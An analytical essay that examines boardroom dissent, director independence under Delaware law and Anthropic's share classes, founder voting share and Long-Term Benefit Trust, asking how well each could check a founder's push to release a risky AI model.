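Boards can also act without voting. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and in at least two cases the board forced out someone whose departure may have looked voluntary from outside. One of these chief executives had stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the board when they got worse. Partly without the figures they needed, the directors took many months to agree that he should go, and several of them then told him so privately. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

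The agenda limited these boards more than the vote did. About six in ten items were updates that nobody voted on. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

Boards rejected all or part of a proposal in 1% of decisions on business issues, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. One board spent two meetings working out which employees should get a company car. Perhaps directors push back more where they feel able to judge for themselves. If so, they may be less likely to challenge a proposal to release an AI model based on technical test results.

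Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that their sample is limited to eleven companies in one small country. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, though owning shares in an AI developer could also discourage a director from delaying a release. The minutes leave out private conversations between directors and the chief executive, who attended virtually every meeting but had no vote.

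Each additional director present at a meeting was associated with a 20% higher likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive and a 28% higher likelihood of a split vote. This is some reason to worry that safety committees of two or three people will dissent too rarely, although larger meetings may have had harder decisions to make.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A chief executive usually has some say in who joins the board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) therefore counts a director as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. It covers about 1,500 large and medium-sized listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent in the conventional sense, but 47% were co-opted. About half of the independent directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to monitor.

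Coles and colleagues mainly tested whether boards dismiss chief executives whose companies do badly. They measured this as an elasticity, the percentage change in the chance of dismissal when the company's stock return rises by 1%. With an average share of co-opted directors, the chance fell by 1.33%. When the share was one standard deviation higher, roughly eight directors in ten instead of five, it fell by 0.48%. With a fully co-opted board it fell by 0.09%, so poor returns hardly affected the chief executive's job. The share of conventionally independent directors made no significant difference. Companies with more co-opted directors also invested more heavily and paid their chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results.

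Correlations like these can mislead, because companies do not choose their boards at random. *External Networking*, a study of ties between chief executives and directors, cites research showing that companies in trouble add independent directors, which makes independence look less useful than it is. Coles and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying a rule change. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American stock exchanges began to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent. Companies that fell short had to recruit new directors, who necessarily joined after the sitting chief executive. The rule therefore also made their boards more co-opted, for reasons unrelated to how each company was doing. The earlier results broadly held up in this test.

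Their measure of dismissal is rough because it counts any chief executive who leaves before 60 as forced out. It would count a young chief executive eased out as quietly as the Israeli one was, but it also counts people who really did leave for a better job.

Social ties matter as well as family and business ties. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for shared backgrounds between directors and chief executives, such as the same university, home region or military service, at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. By the conventional test, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, had 13 directors in 2000. Ten passed the conventional test, but only five were still independent when social ties counted. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to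 the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Hwang and Kim found that conventional independence alone made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. Where the board was also socially independent of the chief executive, average pay was $3.3 million lower, about a quarter of the typical package, and dismissal was more closely linked to poor results. But a shared university is a crude sign of friendship, and some directors counted as friends on that basis may barely have known the chief executive.

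Some research points to benefits of friendly boards. The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue that a chief executive tells a friendly board more, which helps it advise and monitor. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, because managers who feel safe in their jobs can take risks with new technology. *The effect of co-opted directors on firm risk during a stressful time* reports that companies with more co-opted directors had lower risk in the 2008 financial crisis, which it attributes to managers' natural caution. However, *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* finds that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay.

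These findings fit together if a co-opted board mostly gives the chief executive what they want. Such a board would let a cautious chief executive run a cautious company, and would put up little resistance to one who wants to build the most capable model first. The studies measure pay, dismissals, patents and share-price risk, so none tests whether a board would stop a dangerous product.

The measure also works poorly for young companies. Coles and colleagues use a director's date of appointment as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over the appointment. If the chief executive founded the company, almost every director joined later, so the board counts as almost entirely co-opted, whoever picked them. Where an outside body chooses the directors, the date is a poor guide to that influence, and it would be better to ask who proposed each director and who could have refused them.

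### What it costs a director to object

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach discuss a 1998 model by the economist Vincent Warther in which a director who openly criticises the chief executive risks losing their seat. In the model, directors therefore avoid dissent and nearly all votes are unanimous. The minutes are consistent with this model, but also with the more benign explanation that boards talk until they agree.

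The evidence from China is better, because listed companies there have had to disclose how individual independent directors vote. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied these votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors who dissented went on to get more outside positions and were less likely to face regulatory penalties. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board, and also in the last 60 days before they or the chair departed.

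The two studies suggest that dissent can benefit directors when outsiders see it, but that many wait to dissent until the person they owe their seat to can no longer punish them. This delay is more direct evidence of capture than a low rate of dissent, because the same directors behave differently once the controlling party has gone. The studies don't prove that dissent causes later success, because directors who are willing to object may also be more able. Directors in a small industry, where a few founders and investors fill many of the seats, may have less to gain from a reputation for objecting.

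### Publishing the debate

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is the best-documented committee in this literature. It has 19 members when every seat is filled. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, matched what members said with how they voted at 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018. Only 6.93% of the votes were no, which is about three no votes for every four meetings.

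Tsang and Yang trained a language model on the transcripts to predict no votes from how a member's words differed from the chair's. They used it to score every member's "hidden dissent" from 0 (strong support) to 1 (strong opposition). In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed warned about inflation and argued for tighter policy, then voted to leave rates unchanged. Hidden dissent rose when inflation rose or unemployment fell, and depended little on members' personal characteristics, which suggests that members were reacting to evidence in ways the vote count didn't show. A high score doesn't prove that a member wanted to vote no. Minehan may have decided that a small rate rise didn't justify a public split.

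The committee also provides a natural experiment in making deliberations public. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed nothing from the tapes was kept afterwards. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

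*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) compared discussions before and after the change, and found that publication made members less likely to voice disagreement with the chair, both on current interest rates and on the likely direction of future policy. But the economy also changed over those years, and a calm economy gives members less to disagree about.

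Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to remove that problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones across 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006. Publicity should affect newer members more because their reputations are less established, while the economy is the same for everyone in the room.

Hansen and colleagues found that after 1993, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the policy discussion, where the chair speaks first, newer members interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how much other members, Greenspan in particular, later talked about the topics a speaker had raised. They found that newer members gained influence, and concluded that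 the benefit of better preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. Their measure tracks what people talked about, so it doesn't show whether interest-rate decisions improved.

Publication may also move the argument into private conversations. A former governor, Laurence Meyer, recalled that the chair used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to say which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, which became stronger when they looked only at the regional bank presidents, most of whom work far from Washington. Distance offers a company board no such protection, since its members can usually telephone each other. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) extends the record back with a new dataset built from transcripts of 1966 to 1990, all from before the change.

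Unlike the chair of a company board, the Fed chair does not choose the other members. The US president nominates the governors, and the regional banks' boards choose the banks' presidents, subject to the governors' approval. The conformity Hansen and colleagues found therefore comes mostly from concern for reputation, and members who owed their seats to the chair might have behaved differently.

The 1993 change also affected only the debate, since the Fed already published how members voted. It therefore cannot settle whether boards should vote in secret to stop a controlling party from paying for decisive votes. The Chinese evidence points towards publishing votes, because dissenters benefited when outsiders could see how they had voted. Publication is also less likely to help a controlling party buy votes when the chief executive sits in on the meeting, as at nearly all the Israeli ones,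 because the controlling party then already knows how everyone voted and only outsiders learn anything new.

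## Law: when a director or shareholder counts as independent

Judges seldom have evidence as good as the Chinese voting records or the Federal Reserve transcripts. When a shareholder complains that a director did what a controlling party wanted, a Delaware court examines the director's ties to that party and decides whether they were strong enough to sway the director. The courts developed this test mostly in disputes over deals between a company and its biggest shareholder, and it is poorly suited to a vote on whether to release a model.

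### What makes a director beholden

Delaware judges presume that a director is independent. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder must show that the director is "beholden" to the controlling party, or so far under its influence that the director has no real discretion left. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp.* (2014) illustrates how much proof this takes.

Ronald Perelman's holding company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43.4% of M&F Worldwide and in 2011 offered to buy the rest. A committee of four M&F Worldwide directors negotiated the price, and some shareholders later argued that three of the four were beholden to Perelman. Carl Webb had made a lot of money in business with him, most recently nine years earlier. Viet Dinh's law firm had earned $200,000 from MacAndrews & Forbes and a company that MacAndrews & Forbes part-owned. The part-owned company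 had also paid Martha Byorum's firm $100,000.

The court found all three independent. Under its test, a tie counts only if it could have affected this particular director's impartiality. A $200,000 fee might be trivial to a high-earning lawyer, and the shareholders had produced no evidence about the directors' finances. Friendship, shared social circles and past business dealings are not enough on their own to show a lack of independence.

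Some months after the deal, one of Perelman's senior executives invited Dinh to join the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company. The court gave this no weight because nothing suggested that Dinh had expected the invitation while he sat on the committee. He may well not have expected it, but in Tirole's model of collusion, favours often take the form of later jobs and introductions. A court that requires evidence that the director expected a favour will miss a discreet exchange of this kind.

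Later decisions took personal loyalty more seriously. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), one director of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had started his career as assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer. The chief executive's family had also led a fundraising effort that put the director's name on a college building. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. He had once voted against the chief executive on whether to split the roles of chair and chief executive, but that vote did not remove the court's doubt.

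### Counting only the other shareholders' votes

Perelman's company also promised not to go ahead unless holders of a majority of the shares it did not own approved, a condition lawyers call a majority-of-the-minority vote. With 43.4% of the shares, Perelman would have needed only another 6.6 points, or about 12% of the other shareholders' stock, to reach a simple majority of all shares. The condition required more than half of the other shareholders' stock, and he got 65.4%.

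The condition changes how closely a court reviews the deal. When a controlling shareholder does business with the company, courts normally apply the entire fairness standard, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. For most other decisions they apply the business judgment rule, which leaves an informed and disinterested decision alone. Before 2014, approval by either an independent committee or the other shareholders only shifted the burden of proof to the people suing.

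In the Perelman case the court held that the business judgment rule applies if the controller agrees from the outset to two protections, a committee and a shareholder vote. The committee must be independent, free to choose its advisers and to reject the deal for good, and careful in negotiating the price. The vote must be informed and free of coercion. The timing matters because a controller who can offer a shareholder vote late in the talks may use it to close the deal instead of raising the price.

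The shareholders who sued objected that directors can be timid and that arbitrageurs, who buy shares to profit from a takeover, vote for almost any offer above the market price. The court answered that timid independent directors are probably the exception, and that a shareholder who votes yes for the money still votes freely. That is a fair answer to the worry about capture, but the votes still aren't statistically independent, because shareholders who all want the same quick profit will tend to make the same mistake.

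In 2024 the court extended the rule to any deal that gives a controlling shareholder a benefit the others don't share. According to *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, the defendants in that case could not rely on the rule because their committee was not wholly independent.

### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's legislature loosened these requirements in March 2025 with *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025), usually called Senate Bill 21. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to controversial Court of Chancery decisions. Delaware also risked losing companies, whose registrations provide much of its budget. Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware dispute over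 Elon Musk's pay.

| | Court decisions up to 2024 | Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deal with a controlling shareholder | Committee and shareholder vote | Either one |
| Deal that buys out the other shareholders | Both | Both |
| Committee | Every member independent | At least two members, all of whom the board has judged disinterested |
| When the controller must accept the shareholder vote | At the outset | Before the deal goes to shareholders |

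A deal is safe from a suit for breach of duty if it meets these conditions or a court finds it fair. Shareholder approval now requires a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. If holders of 60% of the disinterested shares vote, holders of just over 30% can approve the deal.

The law also narrows who counts as a controlling stockholder. A person qualifies by holding a majority of the votes for directors or by having the right to fill a majority of the board's seats. Otherwise, the person must hold at least a third of the votes, run the business, and have power equivalent to a majority holder's. People who act together under an agreement can qualify as a group.

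This category is much narrower than that of controlling parties. It excludes a chief executive who has 30% of the votes but no right to appoint the board, however much control they have in practice. It also excludes a chief executive with no shares whose staff would leave with them, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to qualify because it elects most of the board, although its purpose is to act as a check.

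If a listed company's board decides that a director passes the stock exchange's independence test for both the company and the controlling shareholder, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A shareholder can rebut this strong presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The exchanges' automatic disqualifications mostly concern jobs, family and payments. The board itself judges whether any other relationship matters, so its opinion of its own members carries a good deal of weight in court.

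In the Perelman case, a fifth director, Bruce Slovin, left the committee within a day because some of his current relationships could raise questions, even though the board had classed him as independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. Today, a director in his position could be presumed independent at the outset.

Under the new law, a director's nomination or election by an interested person is not in itself evidence that the director lacks independence. Coles and colleagues found that the chief executive's influence over appointments predicted weak monitoring better than conventional independence did, so the law disregards what may be the more useful sign. But a majority shareholder elects the whole board of most companies it controls, so without this rule almost no director there could qualify as independent.

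Senate Bill 21 also limits which company records a shareholder can inspect before suing. The permitted records include minutes, papers that went to the board and directors' independence questionnaires, none of which would record a founder's threat to a director by telephone. Courts can order the company to produce other records only in restricted circumstances.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, soon challenged the law. He had sued over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded that a committee had approved the purchase, that the board had judged the committee's members independent under New York Stock Exchange standards, and that shareholders had not voted on it. Without a shareholder vote, the deal would have been open to a fairness review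 under the old rule, but under the new one the committee's approval could be enough to avoid that review.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026. Rutledge had argued that the law took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and wrongly wiped out existing claims, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026). The judges replied that the Court of Chancery can still hear such claims, and that other Delaware statutes already block some remedies. They also accepted that the law applies to past deals, except in cases already pending by 17 February 2025, because the legislature had clearly said so. They did not decide whether the exchange's test identifies independent directors well.

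### Buying shareholders' votes

Shareholders may vote in their own interest, and courts no longer expect them to exercise independent judgement on each other's behalf. In older cases, American courts treated vote buying as void, partly because they thought each shareholder should be able to rely on the others' judgement. The Delaware Court of Chancery moved away from that view in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982).

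Jet Capital owned 35% of the shares of Texas International Airlines, including enough of one class to veto a merger, and it planned to block one that would have cost it about $800,000 in tax. It dropped its opposition after the airline lent it $3.3 million at 5% interest, which let it avoid the tax. The court had no doubt that this was vote buying, meaning that a shareholder agrees to vote as someone else directs in return for a personal benefit. But a committee of three directors with no link to Jet Capital had negotiated the loan, and a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders had approved it after full disclosure. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a court can set a bought vote aside after testing it for fairness, but the vote isn't automatically void.

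In *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a fight for control of a marketing company's board. Donald Kurz, a director, led a group that was 116,325 votes short a few days before the deadline. Over the final weekend, he paid Peter Boutros, a former employee, $225,000 for Boutros's interest in 150,000 shares and the right to vote them. That was $1.50 a share when the market price was about $0.95, so Kurz paid roughly $82,500 above the market price for votes that could decide who ran the company.

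The court found no improper vote buying, because Kurz had bought the financial risk along with the votes. It was concerned about people who vote shares without bearing the consequences for the shares' value. Kurz lost anyway, because an agreement between Boutros and the company barred Boutros from transferring the shares before 2011.

This reasoning protects shareholders' financial interests. A developer's safety trust separates votes from profit so that its trustees can vote for measures that cost shareholders money. Delaware permits this separation when the charter creates the voting rights, but the courts' usual reason for trusting a shareholder's vote doesn't apply to trustees.

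A board seat can also be offered in exchange for votes. In *Portnoy v. Cryo-Cell* (2008), managers facing a contested election won a large shareholder's support by adding him to their list of candidates. The Court of Chancery accepted this because other shareholders could vote on him. But it objected to a secret promise of a second seat and ordered a new election. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Defines Illegal Vote Buying* reports the general rule that a shareholder's contract with the company to vote for management is valid if the company announces it publicly.

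Directors may never sell their votes, even on terms that would be allowed for shareholders, because they owe the company a duty of loyalty. But a sale is hard to prove, because in Dal Bó's scheme for buying a committee, every director votes yes and the controlling party pays nobody, so a court would have no payment to trace.

### Waivers and exemptions

Founders can hold their shares through a limited liability company (LLC), as Anthropic's do. Delaware law lets an LLC's members agree to reduce or eliminate the duties they and their managers would otherwise owe one another, including the duty of loyalty. Members cannot waive the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing, but courts use it mainly to fill gaps in the written agreement. Members could therefore agree that four of seven will direct the LLC's votes, and the other three would have little ground for complaint when the votes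 are cast against their wishes. Directors of the corporation whose shares the LLC holds can't escape their duty of loyalty in this way.

Such a waiver applies only among the members. If their company is a corporation's controlling stockholder, it can still owe duties to that corporation and its other stockholders, though Senate Bill 21 frees controllers from paying damages for carelessness alone.

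Stock exchanges have their own exemption for controlled companies such as Anthropic, which don't need a mostly independent board or independent directors overseeing executive pay and nominations. A company that uses the exemption must disclose it and still needs an independent audit committee.

The exemption is reasonable when the controller is an outside investor who wants to monitor management. A majority owner would choose the board anyway and has good reason to dismiss a bad chief executive. That argument fails when the controllers also manage the company, as at a company its founders own and run. The independence rules would be most useful there, but the founders can opt out of them. Senate Bill 21 still lets such a company protect a deal with its founders if it can find two directors whom the board judges disinterested.

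### Who can go to court

A shareholder with a large enough stake to sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance its interests might persuade a judge to stop a decision, but would rarely win damages. Charters can excuse directors from damages for carelessness. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests properly is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith.

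A charity that controls a company has no shareholders, so the main outside check on it is the state attorney general, who protects charitable assets, including the charity's votes in the company, on the public's behalf. An attorney general can demand documents, sue directors who misuse their position, and negotiate terms when the charity restructures, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI.

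Founders cannot remove an attorney general as they might remove a director of the charity, and the office holds no shares. But attorneys general choose which cases to bring, oversee many other charities, and in both of these states must win elections. They can also enforce only the charity's purpose and its directors' duties, so they have little basis for acting against a nonprofit board that honestly judges a dangerous release to be consistent with its mission.

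### Most releases are not self-dealing

Suppose a founder who controls a developer wants to release a risky model. If the founder gains only through a rising share price, like every other shareholder, the release is not a controlling stockholder transaction, so it needs neither committee approval nor a majority-of-the-minority vote. If the developer instead licenses the model to another company that the founder owns, the rules on self-dealing apply. The licence would receive far closer scrutiny than the release, even if the licence were harmless and the release catastrophic.

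Requiring the other shareholders to approve releases would not fix this. A majority-of-the-minority vote protects them from the founder, but a release mostly endangers people who own no shares, and the other shareholders, like the founder, profit from it.

A court would therefore usually apply the business judgment rule to a vote to release a model. The directors' independence would matter again if a shareholder sued on the company's behalf. The shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the case, unless at least half the directors could not decide impartially. On a seven-member board, the shareholder would have to show this for four directors, using the same test of who is beholden.

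The most promising route left is the duty of oversight, which the Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Poor judgement is not enough to breach the duty, and plaintiffs rarely win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* was also an oversight case, brought after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and managers did not pass on alarming test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go past the first stage because food safety was essential to an ice-cream company. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes killed 346 people,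 and the case settled for $237.5 million.

By analogy, a developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would be legally exposed. One whose safety committee met monthly and received reports would probably be safe, even if the founder had picked every member and the reports left out the worst results. Courts check that a reporting system exists and that directors didn't knowingly disregard it, but they don't assess whether its conclusions are sound.

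The Blue Bell suit also concerned the company's losses rather than the victims'. After the recall, Blue Bell had to accept outside investment on terms that hurt its shareholders. Any damages in such a case go to the company. A director who expects a risky release to profit shareholders therefore has less to fear from this duty than one who expects it to ruin them.

Judges have also been more willing to apply the duty to lawbreaking than to business risks, so voluntary safety policies are a weak basis for a claim. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This could make it easier to sue directors who knowingly let management ignore the framework.

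In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards. A head of safety testing who deliberately hid a bad result from the board could therefore be liable to the company. But a shareholder would first have to learn of the result, and it would not appear in the board papers that shareholders can inspect.

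## Governing documents: Anthropic's trust, founder company and board

Delaware law leaves most questions about who votes on what to a company's charter. Anthropic rewrote its charter before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The new version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most directors, while the founders control almost every other shareholder vote. Anthropic said in its prospectus that this structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

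The first of the seven draft prospectuses had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added the share, and with it the founders' power. In September 2026 Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

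### Five classes of share

The charter creates five classes of shares, three of which carry no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) describes most of the five classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit covers Class E.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other insiders | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
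| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Only what the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Limited matters" | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. These carry 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express. The seven founders together therefore have about 11% on top of the Class F share, or roughly 61% if they all vote the same way. They can vote their Class A shares differently, because Founder LLC's decision binds only the Class F share. A founder can sometimes keep the votes on shares he or she gives away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised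 funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money.

The Class F share pays its holders nothing, but the founders still have a large financial interest in how they vote it. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so 240 million shares are about 1.4% of the company. They would be worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters reported before the listing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

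If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A and gain votes, which dilutes the other Class A holders but not the founders. But a partner may not need votes to have influence, because a large supplier can bargain over prices and delivery dates. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

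Class E is the hardest to assess. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes its votes as covering "specified protections" but does not list them. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so Class E may help change the trust's powers. If it does, employees could protect the trust by refusing to join the founders. But the founders are also their managers, and many employees own stock, so their votes may not be very free.

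### How seven founders cast one share

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total vote, because its number of votes adjusts on the date set for each vote. If Class A holders have 7 billion votes, the Class F share has 7 billion × 50.1/49.9, or about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share also gains about a billion votes.

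Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven work at Anthropic. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member, though the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. It normally takes four votes to direct the share, but some decisions need more.

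If no majority forms among Founder LLC's members, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum, so the Class A holders in effect decide. The Legal 500 expects investors to ask about this tie-breaker and thinks the company has a good answer. But it will rarely apply while Founder LLC has seven members, because a yes-or-no vote can tie only if an abstention, absence or departure leaves an even number of votes. The fallback would matter more for decisions with a higher threshold, if it applies to them. If five votes were needed, for example, three dissenters could send the question to the Class A holders.

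Even then, outside investors would not have the question to themselves. The founders' own shares make up about 22% of Class A.

Fewer people are needed to direct the Class F share as founders leave. A majority is still four with six members, but it is three with five or four members, and two with three members. The share lasts as long as three eligible founders remain, so two people could eventually control 50.1% of the general vote. The arrangement has no end date, and a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep their vote on how the Class F share is directed.

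The arrangement starts to end if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes the share back, without paying for it, after a further 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. In either case, Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Press accounts refer to "eligible" or "continuing" founders without explaining how a founder stops being one, and this may be the most important missing detail. Five of the seven founders hold jobs below the chief executive and the president, so if founders lose their vote on leaving the company, whoever can dismiss an executive could also remove a voter from Founder LLC. The seven votes would be much harder to capture if founders keep them after leaving, because a founder who resigned in protest could go on voting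 against the others.

### When two members always agree

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the outcome, given how the others voted. If seven people vote on a motion that needs four yes votes, and six of them vote as if each tossed a fair coin, the seventh is pivotal only when the other six split three to three. Six coins can land in 64 ways, and 20 of those give an even split, so the probability is 20/64, or 31.25%.

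Now suppose two of the seven always agree and the other five vote at random. The pair is pivotal if the other five cast exactly two or three yes votes, because the motion then gets the four votes it needs only if the pair votes yes. The five can vote in 32 equally likely ways, of which ten give two yes votes and ten give three, so the probability that the pair is pivotal is 20/32, or 62.5%.

The pair is therefore pivotal twice as often as one member alone, and it gets the result it wants 81.25% of the time, compared with 65.6% for one member. Three members who always agree are pivotal 87.5% of the time, and four who always agree win every vote. A pair also becomes more powerful when other members leave. It is pivotal 75% of the time among five members and decides every vote among three.

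This arithmetic assumes that each of seven voters tosses a coin, which real people don't do, and it isn't a claim about any of Anthropic's founders. If all seven usually agree, no single vote decides most questions, and their seven votes are worth fewer than seven independent ones. The Straits Times recounts that the seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. Some of them met more than a decade ago. Their long agreement could make the company steadier, but it also makes one founder less likely to catch an error the other six have made.

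### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan to add a special class of shares to an ordinary public benefit corporation and let trustees use them to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

In October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October.

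Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic wrote in one announcement that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". That could mean a courtesy call or something close to a veto. Short terms also make trustees less independent of each other, because a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of colleagues every year. This makes it easier to drop bad trustees, but also awkward ones. If the trust decides by majority, three trustees who agree could replace the other two within a year.

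Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. This distinguishes them from the founders and most directors. But Anthropic's announcements don't make clear who sets the trustees' pay, or whether anyone can remove a trustee before their one-year term ends. If the company sets their pay, trustees can still depend on it even if they hold no shares.

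Besides choosing directors, the trust advises the board and management. According to Popular AI, the prospectus states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees also cannot order the directors they choose to vote a certain way, because every director of a Delaware company owes duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever elected them.

The trust has a few rights to information. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. In safety policy, the trust and the board share the approval described earlier, for going ahead partly because other companies' models already pose the danger. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai), a pseudonymous blog post and so a weaker source,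 adds that the trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

Anthropic has called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but it would be a slow check on any particular release. Suppose management plans to launch a model in two weeks, and the trustees think it is dangerous but the directors they elected disagree. The trustees would have to find up to four people willing to serve, remove the sitting directors and elect the new ones. The new board would then have to meet and vote before the launch. The trust seems better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction, or to choosing directors who would ask hard questions in the first place.

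### Who can change or dissolve the trust

The certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before the listing, required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes to turn the Class T share into ordinary shares. loops infers that any way of overriding the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust, and guesses that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an older certificate also required 75% of the board to approve changes to the trust's position in the charter, and criticizes the company for describing shareholders' power over the trust only vaguely.

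The founders' share changes the effect of any such override. Suppose holders of 75% of the general vote (an invented figure) could rewrite the trust's powers. The founders together have about 61%, so they would need another 14 points, or a little over a third of everyone else's votes. Outside investors have only about 39%, so they could never reach 75% without the founders. Under such a rule, the founders' share protects the trust from investors but makes it easier for the founders to override. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on whether founders or investors are more likely to want to remove the trust.

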